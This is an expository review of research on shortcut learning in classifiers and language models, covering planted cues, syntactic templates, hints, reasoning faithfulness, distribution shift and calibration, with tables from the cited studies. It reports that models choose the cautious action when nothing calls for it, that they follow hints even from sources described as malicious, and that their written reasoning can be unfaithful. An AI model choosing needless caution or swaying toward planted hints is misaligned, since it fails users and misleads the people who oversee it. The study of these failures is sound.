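Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted cues in prompts for GPT-2 and OPT, two families of early open models. Each prompt contained four labelled reviews. The researchers added the sentence "This is a shortcut" to the examples with one label, then to test reviews with the other label. The examples in the prompt fit two rules, one about sentiment and one about the added sentence, just as Spanish code and English prose did in the feature-strength experiment.

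| Model | Original accuracy, SST-2 film reviews (%) | Fall on SST-2 (points) | Fall on MR film reviews (points) | Fall on CR product reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 49.8 |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1 | 27.4 | 17.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5 | 23.6 | 20.1 | 49.2 |
| OPT 13B | 96.0 | 33.7 | 31.2 | 34.6 |

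On MR, GPT-2 large fell to about 11% accuracy, far below guessing, so its predictions clearly depended on the sentence. Two controls support this reading, since accuracy fell sharply only when the sentence was in both the examples and the test reviews. Accuracy changed by at most 6.4 points when the sentence was only in the examples, and by less than four points when it was only in the test reviews.

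Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. The results on film reviews roughly fit this conclusion, although GPT-2 base started near chance and had little accuracy to lose on most tests. The results on product reviews don't fit it, since the largest OPT model had the smallest drop in accuracy. The results also don't fit on a test of extracting a director's name from a question about a film, where a planted word lowered OPT 1.3B's score by 15.6 points and OPT 13B's by only 6.6.

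In the same study, planting the cue in one of a prompt's eight examples reduced accuracy more than planting it in four. Adding more examples made the drop smaller, but choosing examples for the best ordinary accuracy did not. A cue in a fixed position, especially at the end, had more effect than one in random positions. A writing style, such as Shakespearean English, also worked as a cue. This is the most likely case in practice, because a developer may take all the examples of one class from the same source.

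### Six cues in one test suite

Yuan and colleagues tested eight prompted models on the three HANS heuristics and on inputs with added negations, added filler phrases, or premises rewritten in biblical style. GPT-4, the best model, correctly classified all the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, on which earlier models had failed. The biblical premises lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 70.0%, though the program that rewrote them may have changed some meanings.

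The effect of a cue also depended on the task. The added negations lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points on NLI but by only about three on sentiment classification (93.0% to 90.2%). A cue's effect on one task is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

The researchers also report that larger models use shortcuts more, mainly from results on Llama 2. The table gives Llama 2's accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs. "Right" means that the overlap suggests the correct answer. The three examples are ordinary MultiNLI pairs chosen at random.

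| Model | No examples, overlap right (%) | No examples, overlap wrong (%) | Three examples, overlap right (%) | Three examples, overlap wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.9 | 40.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 | 42.2 | 97.5 | 48.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.9 | 40.7 | 100.0 | 3.6 |

With three examples, the 70B model predicted entailment for nearly every pair in all three HANS sets. Without examples, it was no worse than the 7B model on the misleading pairs in any set. The failure came from combining this model with these examples, not from size alone. Developers should therefore test the exact prompt they plan to use, because adding examples can create a problem that the instructions alone did not have.

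### Sentence patterns linked to topics

Training can also teach a model to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) call a frequent sequence of parts of speech a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template, and a model they tested answered "France" to both.

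To study the link under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 factual statements. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own template. They then tested five versions of each prompt, both in the fact's own template and in one from another type of fact. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Version of the prompt | 1B, own template | 1B, other template | 13B, own template | 13B, other template |
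|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a different pattern | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing key words with their antonyms barely changed accuracy, whereas using another fact type's template roughly halved it. The larger model handled paraphrases better but was just as sensitive to the change of template. The pattern alone was not enough, because substituting random words with the same parts of speech left few answers correct.

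The design makes the drop between templates hard to judge. The researchers used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", to avoid giving away the topic. Such a sentence could be completed with a city's country or with the person the city was named after, and only the template indicates which, so a model has to use the template to do the task. The experiment shows that models readily learn this kind of link, but not that they would follow it over a clear statement of what the user wants.

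Shaib and colleagues also tested models as their developers released them, using templates from a public collection of training instructions. They could not see which templates went with which topics in each model's training, so they inferred this from the model's accuracy. This method itself creates part of the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar templates. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on sentiment with familiar templates and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. On NLI, the scores were 0.61 and 0.46. The much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.84 and 0.81 on NLI. Its sentiment scores were sometimes higher with familiar templates and sometimes higher with unfamiliar ones, and all of them are close to multiples of 1/18, which suggests a very small test set. GPT-4o's sentiment results resembled OLMo's.

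The same idea gives a simple check for a prompted classifier. Rewriting the input in a different sentence pattern should not change the answer, and using a familiar pattern for a different topic should not produce the old topic's answer.

### Short distances and unstated requirements

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test, only five of 53 models answered correctly every time.

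*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the distance and the unstated requirement combine in seven open models. It measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model treated the need for the car as decisive, its log-odds for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance.

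The two curves had a similar shape in every model. The log-odds of walking fell as the distance grew, and the car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. Six of the seven models still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and three kilometres.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but its curve had the same shape. It preferred walking only weakly even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, with log-odds of 0.9. The car wash lowered its log-odds by 2.5 on average, enough for it to choose driving at any distance. If tested on one question, this model would have appeared to understand the requirement.

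The requirement acts here like the cue in the formula with λ, adding a fixed amount to the log-odds. Adding is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence, but the need to bring the car rules out walking, however short the distance.

The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, so these curves do not show how the models behave when they can reason first.

### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

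Unlike most cues, a hint can be good evidence. A model can reasonably give some weight to a professor's opinion, but the size of the hint's effect should match the reliability of its source.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B, three small reasoning models that write out their reasoning before every answer. They gave each model 800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They added a sentence to each question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (C)", and chose the option without regard to whether it was correct. In other versions, the opinion came from "my friend" or "my dog". They ran each version 200 or 500 times and counted the answers.

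Their results fit a simple formula:

log-odds with the hint = log-odds without it + α(source) + η(question, option).

The source's strength α is the same for every question. The term η captures how much more or less a hint shifts the model on a particular question, and it averages about zero at any starting probability between 0.1 and 0.9. So a given source adds about the same amount to an option's log-odds, on average, whether the option started out unlikely or likely. For Qwen and Gemma, even the dog's hint added at least 2, which is enough to raise a probability of 0.20 to 0.65 or one of 0.50 to 0.88.

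The professor's hints had the most effect, while the friend's and the dog's had nearly the same effect as each other. The friend's and the dog's hints also affected largely the same questions, with a correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 between their effects. A tester can therefore use one or two harmless hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to sway.

To check the size of the shift against a source's reliability, the researchers told Qwen and Gemma how often a predictor was right. Suppose it names the correct option with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the option it names is correct, it had a probability r of naming it. If some other option is correct, that probability was (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, the hint should change the log-odds by

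log [3r/(1 − r)].

This is zero at r = 0.25, the accuracy of guessing, and negative below that. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.95 should add 5.89, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the named option even when the predictor was described as never right. They also moved by about 0.44 towards an answer from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". Warnings not to trust a quoted passage reduced the effect of the hint inside it by one or two, but did not remove the effect.

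The models did understand a direct denial. When the professor said that the answer was not C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. They failed specifically at working out what a source's unreliability implies.

One possible cause is training that rewards agreement. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on artificial questions and rewarded it for choosing the hinted answer, whether or not the source was informative. After this training, hints from the uninformative source also had a substantial effect. This does not establish how the three language models developed the behavior. The researchers also note that the number of runs limited them to models of two to four billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

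A simpler test needs only two runs. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) counts a piece of reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. Single runs can mislead, because a model that ignores hints and gets a question right half the time will meet this definition in a quarter of cases (0.5 × 0.5). Repeating each version of the question and comparing how often the answers are right avoids this problem.

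### Whether written-out reasoning helps

The models Guo tested followed hints even though they reasoned before answering. One Qwen trace included the conclusion that the model had to trust "the Dog's intuition". Yuan and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step can nevertheless reduce their reliance on a cue. The table gives accuracy on the HANS constituent pairs, in which the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

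| Model | Direct answer, heuristic right (%) | Direct answer, heuristic wrong (%) | With steps, heuristic right (%) | With steps, heuristic wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 80.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 77.9 | 47.2 | 74.9 | 58.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.9 | 0.8 | 53.9 | 41.7 |

GPT-4 improved by 14 points where the heuristic misleads and lost almost nothing elsewhere. Llama 2 13B gained 41 points where the heuristic misleads but lost 42 on the other half, because it went from predicting entailment for almost everything to answering at random. The steps did not always help GPT-4, whose accuracy on misleading subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

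Reasoning can protect against a cue only if the answer depends on the written steps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested this in four fine-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters by giving each model the steps it had written for a different question. This changed 53–75% of each model's answers and lowered its accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. They also tested versions of the models that reason in unreadable internal vectors instead of words. Swapping those vectors changed only 8–23% of the answers and hardly affected accuracy. These versions also relied on planted cues, such as a bias towards certain answer options.

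However, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of leading open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answer. The two findings are compatible because a swap replaces the whole trace, including any statement of the answer, while removing some steps leaves the rest in place. As the experiments with shuffled traces suggested, a model may need only the part that contains the answer.

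### Learning cues from reasoning data

Experiments with small models trained from scratch show when a model learns to use the written steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained the models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. One training example turns 2 × 9 − 19 into 18 − 19 and then into 96. In testing, they replaced the 18 with a random number. If the 18 becomes 30, a model that follows the written step should answer 11, while one that calculates directly from the question should still answer 96.

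With error-free training data, both rules fit perfectly, and the models learned to follow the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, because the last step takes one operation and the whole question takes two. They then trained models on data in which some of the written steps were wrong. Below a certain error rate, the models still followed the steps. Above it, they still wrote a step but increasingly ignored it when answering.

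In that experiment, the easiest rule was also the intended one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, instead made a cue easier to use than the calculation. Their models evaluated nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each stage (4, then 6, then 7). In each of six versions of the training data, some feature of the trace always agreed with the final answer, but in the test data it no longer did.

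One model had access to the whole trace at every step, while a second had access only to the part of the calculation it was processing, which hid the planted cue.

| Planted cue | Whole trace, cue valid (%) | Whole trace, cue broken (%) | Whole trace, answers that followed the broken cue (%) | Separate parts, cue broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A value returned deep in the calculation | 100.0 | 7.0 | 92.7 | 87.3 |
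| A hidden intermediate number | 99.7 | 0.3 | 99.3 | 86.0 |
| A combination of distant results | 100.0 | 10.3 | 88.0 | 95.7 |
| A combination of results near the answer | 100.0 | 1.0 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| A combination weighted by position | 100.0 | 14.7 | 69.7 | 97.0 |
| Whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0 | 9.7 | 90.3 | 99.7 |

The model that saw the whole trace was trained on complete, correct calculations, and it answered in-distribution questions almost perfectly. On the new questions, most of its wrong answers matched the cue. Training a model on correct reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that it learns the reasoning. Like a model trained on labels, it tends to learn the easiest rule that fits the data.

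Hiding the rest of the trace worked because every planted cue was outside the part the model was working on. This method can't remove a cue inside that part, such as a misleading word in the question itself. The models also had only six layers and no other training, and no training example contradicted the cue. A pretrained language model can also use what it learned in pretraining, and real reasoning data is less uniform.

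Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of example answers, can also produce a shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that could search the web or run code. The researchers planted a made-up index tag in the factual questions used for training, where searching was useful. When they added the tag to maths problems, unnecessary searches rose by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. Tags planted in maths questions produced no comparable rise in code use. This may be because the agents had improved at the factual questions during training but hardly at the maths.

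### Leading models on paired questions

Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed acknowledged that results from small open models don't automatically apply to the strongest ones. Some reported failures no longer occur. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on certain puzzles. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI attributes this to a quirk of training and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one attempt. Such a model can clearly do more than match surface patterns, but it may still rely on a surface cue to answer an everyday question.

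Li and colleagues tested this on ten models, including some of the strongest available in July 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes an unstated requirement and reverses the best choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed.

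The table gives the share of runs in which each model chose the action the requirement calls for, such as driving. Selectivity is the difference between the two shares. It is 1 for a model that always responds correctly to the edit and 0 for one whose choices the edit does not affect.

| Model | Requirement present | Requirement absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
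| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a requirement, so it no longer shows the original car-wash failure. But it chose the cautious action in 18% of the runs where there was no reason to. It would have ranked first of the ten models on a test made only of questions like the car wash, but it ranked fourth on the pairs. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the pairs.

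Some other models still showed the old failure. When something had to be physically present, as the car must be at a car wash, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of runs. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the ten models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

Telling four of the models to think step by step changed their selectivity by between −0.013 and +0.009. This suggests that the instruction adds little to a model that already reasons. It doesn't show the effect of reasoning itself, because the models kept their default settings and at least one, DeepSeek R1, reasons before every answer anyway. A different prompt, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on an earlier benchmark without such closely matched pairs, but lowered its selectivity by 0.044 on the 100 pairs.

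The grading method can hide or create these errors. When GPT-5.4 graded responses using a note that described the requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on questions where the requirement no longer applied. Using only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 cases correctly.

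## What happens to accuracy and confidence on new inputs

A shortcut lowers accuracy only when the cue becomes less reliable than it was in training. An ordinary held-out test can't measure this loss. If a developer shuffles a dataset and keeps 20% of it for testing, the cue predicts the same labels in the test data as in the training data.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) reports that a multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, had a macro F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the collection of Urdu news it was fine-tuned on. Fake articles in that collection average 117 words and real ones 35. In a second collection, where half the articles are fake and both classes average 160 to 170 words, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake. This is consistent with the model having learned to treat long articles as fake.

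Haroon gives the macro F1 on the second collection as 0.005. Labelling every article fake would give a macro F1 of about 0.33 on balanced data, so 0.005 is probably the F1 for real articles alone. A model trained on the second collection and tested on the first scored 0.771, so the two collections share some useful signal.

### How a cue can change

The company whose complaints often begin "Dear Manager" might have a classifier that treats the greeting as evidence of a complaint and its absence as evidence of an ordinary message.

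| Change | How it could happen | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| The cue disappears. | A new web form has no greeting line. | The classifier misses complaints. |
| The cue loses its link to the label. | The website suggests the greeting to all customers, and half of them use it. | It misses complaints without the greeting and flags ordinary messages with it. |
| The cue reverses. | Complaints move to a form without a greeting, while other customers still write "Dear Manager". | It makes the same two errors, but on most messages where it follows the cue. |

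If a cue disappears, the classifier may be unharmed, provided it treats the absence as neutral and relies on the content. If the cue comes to signal the opposite label, accuracy can fall far below chance, as in Matton and colleagues' experiment. The Urdu case is an extreme example of a cue losing its link to the label. Nearly every article in the second collection was long, whether real or fake, so nearly all the errors were real articles labelled fake.

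### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a classifier follows a cue on 60% of inputs and judges the other 40% by their content, with 85% accuracy. If the cue points to the correct label with probability r, then

accuracy = 0.60 × r + 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.60r + 0.34.

| How often the cue is right | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 91% |
| 50%, no link to the label | 64% |
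| 5%, reversed | 37% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. The developer can see the risk before the data changes by calculating accuracy separately for each combination of cue and label. The classifier scores 94% (60% + 34%) when the cue is right and 34% when it is wrong.

| Group | Share of an in-distribution test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint with the greeting | 47.5% | 94% |
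| Complaint without the greeting | 2.5% | 34% |
| Ordinary message with the greeting | 2.5% | 34% |
| Ordinary message without the greeting | 47.5% | 94% |

Worst-group accuracy is therefore 34%, and overall accuracy can't fall below that if only the groups' shares change. In their work on generative classifiers, Li and colleagues call such a change "subpopulation shift" and a move to a new source "domain shift". A new source can also change the texts within each group, so overall accuracy there can fall below 34%.

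An in-distribution test set can therefore expose a shortcut, but only if someone suspects the cue and the set contains enough exceptions. A test set of 1,000 messages would have just 25 in each of the small groups. An accuracy of 34% on 25 messages has a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 53%, so deliberately collecting more of these messages is worthwhile.

Real classifiers usually add the cue to the other evidence, as in the formula with λ, so accuracy can differ between the two small groups.

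### Problems with worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy depends on how researchers define the groups. For CivilComments, the collection of online comments, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses four groups, based on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any of eight identities. Ravuru and Srivastava use 16. Dividing groups more finely usually lowers the worst group's accuracy, so a score on four groups is not comparable with a score on 16.

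The minimum can also rise just because a classifier answers "toxic" more often, as the generative classifier described earlier may have done. Ravuru and Srivastava describe the opposite trade-off, in which weakening the link between identities and toxicity led to fewer false alarms on comments that mention a group but more missed abuse aimed at that group. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) deals with this by using balanced accuracy within each identity, which is the mean of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments.

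They also measured how much chance affects the minimum. On CivilComments, they compared 36 prompts for the language model Gemma 3 12B with their original prompt. The best of the 36 raised the worst group's balanced accuracy by 1.9 points. But even if none of the prompts were better than the original, noise alone would make the best of 36 appear to gain 2.7 points on average.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In a toxicity test in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the lowest, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Reporting accuracy for every group, and the change for the group that started lowest, avoids this problem.

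### Splits that remove the keywords

A developer can imitate the disappearance of cues by dividing a dataset so that the strongest keywords in the training set don't occur in the test set. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, built such splits in four steps:

1. Train a naive Bayes classifier on all the texts and take the words and phrases with the largest weights for each class.
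2. Within each class, link every text to the keywords it contains.
3. Find the clusters of texts that share keywords directly or through other texts.
4. Put the largest cluster in the training set and the others in the test set. If the test set is too small, repeat with fewer keywords.

For research abstracts on artificial intelligence, the training keywords included "reinforcement learning" and the test keywords included "bayesian networks". Most other words occurred in both the training and test abstracts. The table compares this split with a random one for two models, logistic regression on word and phrase counts and a BiLSTM (a network that reads text in both directions).

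| Task | Logistic regression, random split (%) | Logistic regression, keyword split (%) | BiLSTM, random split (%) | BiLSTM, keyword split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research field, 127 classes | 65.2 | 40.6 | 67.8 | 46.5 |
| Film rating, 5 classes | 60.0 | 41.9 | 64.8 | 48.9 |
| Film sentiment, 2 classes | 90.5 | 80.6 | 91.4 | 83.1 |

The BiLSTM lost 21.3, 15.9 and 8.3 points, only slightly less than logistic regression, so it depended on keywords almost as much. (The paper prints the second loss as 18.9, but its own scores give 15.9.)

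Many of these keywords are legitimate evidence, though. A paper about reinforcement learning belongs under artificial intelligence, so the split tests how well a classifier handles new terminology more than whether it uses a shortcut. The test texts may also be harder, because texts with many keywords are more likely to end up in the largest cluster, which leaves texts with fewer clues for the test. Training a classifier on some of the test clusters and testing it on the rest would show how much of the loss comes from their difficulty.

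### Planted words, styles and concepts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues of three kinds in restaurant and other business reviews from Yelp, short texts labelled by emotion, and beer reviews:

- Word cues were "honestly", a set of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, or an opening sentence that named either a country or a city.
- Style cues were formal or casual wording, or an imitation of Shakespeare or Hemingway. A language model rewrote the texts.
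- Concept cues used the aroma of a beer when the task was to rate its feel in the mouth. Either the mention of aroma or the opinion of it went with the rating.

In the Yelp training data, the chance that a review contained "honestly" rose from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. The table gives macro F1 on each, in that order. A2R and CR are methods designed to resist shortcuts by picking out the part of the text that justifies the label.

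| Cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | A2R | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp | 0.625, 0.314 | 0.514, 0.472 | 0.555, 0.456 | 0.536, 0.438 | 0.533, 0.324 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway, Yelp | 0.605, 0.271 | 0.626, 0.572 | 0.515, 0.432 | 0.489, 0.127 | 0.496, 0.280 |
| Country or city, emotions | 0.845, 0.418 | 0.740, 0.721 | 0.778, 0.767 | 0.461, 0.450 | 0.669, 0.322 |
| Formal or casual, emotions | 0.805, 0.313 | 0.707, 0.348 | 0.735, 0.421 | 0.509, 0.220 | 0.582, 0.397 |
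| Opinion of aroma, beer | 0.905, 0.694 | 0.797, 0.772 | 0.667, 0.441 | 0.775, 0.610 | 0.781, 0.570 |

The Llama models mostly lost less than BERT, but they still lost more than 0.3 on formality. The country and city names barely affected A2R. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because A2R selects whole sentences and the names appeared in a separate sentence. A2R also started from a much lower score than BERT and lost more than BERT on the Yelp reviews in an author's style. AFR, a third method that gives more weight to minority examples, lost about as much as BERT in most rows.

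The researchers conclude that a larger model is not always more robust. Their most striking example is Llama 2 13B, which fell from 0.723 to 0.161 on "honestly". However, a division error appears where the variance of that model's accuracy should be, which suggests a single run. Its accuracy on unmodified reviews was 17.6%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five ratings, so something else may have gone wrong.

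### Do planted cues exaggerate the problem?

Researchers who plant a cue choose how strong it is, and a nearly perfect cue can make a classifier look worse than it would be in use. Zhou and colleagues tested this by weakening the cue. At 60% strength, for example, "honestly" appeared in 60% of the five-star training reviews instead of all of them. These are BERT's accuracies on Yelp:

| Strength in training | Cue as in training (%) | Unmodified reviews (%) | Cue reversed (%) |
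|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.4 | 54.0 | 36.4 |
| 80% | 62.8 | 59.1 | 54.2 |
| 60% | 61.4 | 61.0 | 58.6 |

Reviewers seldom write "honestly", so the unmodified reviews show roughly what happens when the cue disappears. With the cue at full strength, accuracy fell 9 points when it disappeared and 27 points when it was reversed. At 60% strength, reversing it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. On the emotion data, the loss from reversal shrank from 71 points to 5.5.

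At 60% strength, the word still never appeared in a one-star training review, so a model that learned the exact proportions would never give one star to a review containing it. BERT's small loss in accuracy suggests that it learned the cue only partly. The objection is therefore right about the size of the effect, and the loss measured with a nearly perfect cue is a poor estimate of the loss from a weaker one.

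Cues in real datasets can also be nearly perfect and harder to remove. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, studied ISOT, a widely used collection with 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Verma removed the name, the topic labels and the duplicate articles, but the F1 of logistic regression on word counts fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. After Verma also deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. The remaining evidence was the publishers' house style, spread over many words.

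### Losses on natural changes of source

Verma then tested the effect of changing the articles. One split put different topics in the training and test sets, such as US politics and world news among the real articles. Another put earlier articles in the training set and later ones in the test set. A third test used LIAR, a set of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The linear classifier used counts of words and word pairs. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

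| Test data | Linear, AUROC | Linear, balanced accuracy (%) | DistilBERT, AUROC | DistilBERT, balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1.00 | 99.1 | 1.00 | 99.9 |
| New topics | 0.99 | 94.8 | 0.97 | 61.3 |
| Later dates | 1.00 | 99.2 | 1.00 | 99.9 |
| LIAR | 0.56 | 54.1 | 0.57 | 54.9 |

On new topics, DistilBERT caught nearly all the fake articles but also labelled about 77% of the real ones fake. Its F1 was 0.26, compared with 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics. Retraining with four other random seeds gave similar results. A developer going by validation score would have chosen DistilBERT over the linear model, which did much better on the new topics.

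A change in class proportions and a poorly placed decision threshold also lowered the F1 scores. Fake articles made up 46% of the random test set but only 12% of the new-topic one, and F1 falls when positive examples become rarer, even if the classifier separates the classes equally well. When Verma restored the original proportions by resampling, the linear model's F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.94 and DistilBERT's from 0.26 to 0.69. With the best possible threshold for the new articles, DistilBERT would have scored 0.80 at the new-topic proportions. Reporting both AUROC and balanced accuracy distinguishes a loss of ranking ability from a poorly placed threshold.

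LIAR is a less controlled comparison because its statements average 18 words, against about 415 for the articles, and may be hard for any classifier to label from the text alone. Training a classifier on LIAR itself would show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the difficulty of the task.

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text on two benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING. A detector trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 96.9 on that benchmark but 67.2 on COLING, a drop of about 30 points. Detectors trained on COLING scored only about 80 on it, so the transferred detector was roughly 13 points behind them. The rest of the drop reflects a harder test.

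### When a reliable cue costs nothing

Splitting the ISOT articles by date caused almost no loss of accuracy, because the publishers kept the same style throughout the period. A classifier that recognises Reuters will keep working as long as the real articles come from Reuters. Splitting by date is often a sensible way to imitate future use, but it can't expose a cue that doesn't change over time.

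In the worked illustration, following the cue gives higher overall accuracy than judging every input by its content, as long as the cue is right more than 85% of the time. But the classifier is right just 34% of the time for customers who complain without the greeting. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a mistake harms them. A developer who keeps such a cue can label a random sample of new texts each month and check how often the cue still points to the correct label.

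A detector may do as well on text from a new source as on text from the source it was trained on. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a RoBERTa detector on MAGE, a large mixed collection. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, it caught 80% of the machine-written texts in MAGE and an average of 90% in HC3, an earlier collection of ChatGPT answers. But when a detector was trained only on peer reviews, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.53 on MAGE.

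### Why good calibration does not rule out a shortcut

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 80% of the texts to which it assigns a confidence of 80%. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

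ECE = Σ (texts in bin / all texts) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

A model can have an ECE of zero and still rely on a shortcut. Suppose the confidence of the classifier in the illustration is 95% when it follows the cue and 85% otherwise. In distribution, both figures equal its accuracy. If the cue loses its link to the label, confidence stays the same but accuracy on the cue-following inputs drops to 50%, so the ECE rises to 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.27. If the cue reverses, the ECE rises to 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

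In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) compared calibration with the use of cue words in five fine-tuned models. They counted a prediction as cued when words with high attribution scores were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label. On AG News, a topic-classification dataset, 92% to 97% of predictions were cued, yet every model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01.

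They conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence for this is weak. Their definition of a shortcut includes "awesome" in a positive review, along with topic words that are legitimate evidence for the label. Some of the calibration figures also look wrong. On film-review sentiment, one model has an F1 of about 94% and an ECE of 0.45, which would require a two-class model to report a confidence near 50% on almost every text. The AG News result supports only the narrower point that a model with a low ECE can still rely heavily on single words.

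Calibration can get much worse when a shortcut stops working. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two models with under a billion parameters were right on only 16% to 21% of the HANS pairs where the constituent heuristic gives the wrong answer. Their expected calibration error on the whole HANS sample rose to about 0.18, while models with at least three billion parameters stayed between 0.025 and 0.087. One of the two small models had the highest accuracy of any model tested on ordinary natural language inference pairs, at 96%.

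Shen and colleagues found more severe overconfidence when they trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested them on the tenth. In the pooled results for all ten domains, 99.4% of the predictions had at least 95% confidence, but only 69% of those were right. The detectors labelled 60% of the human texts as machine-written with near certainty. The average AUROC was still 0.93, because the machine-written texts usually scored even higher. Shen and colleagues did not identify the cues responsible, so some of the errors may have causes other than bag-of-words shortcuts.

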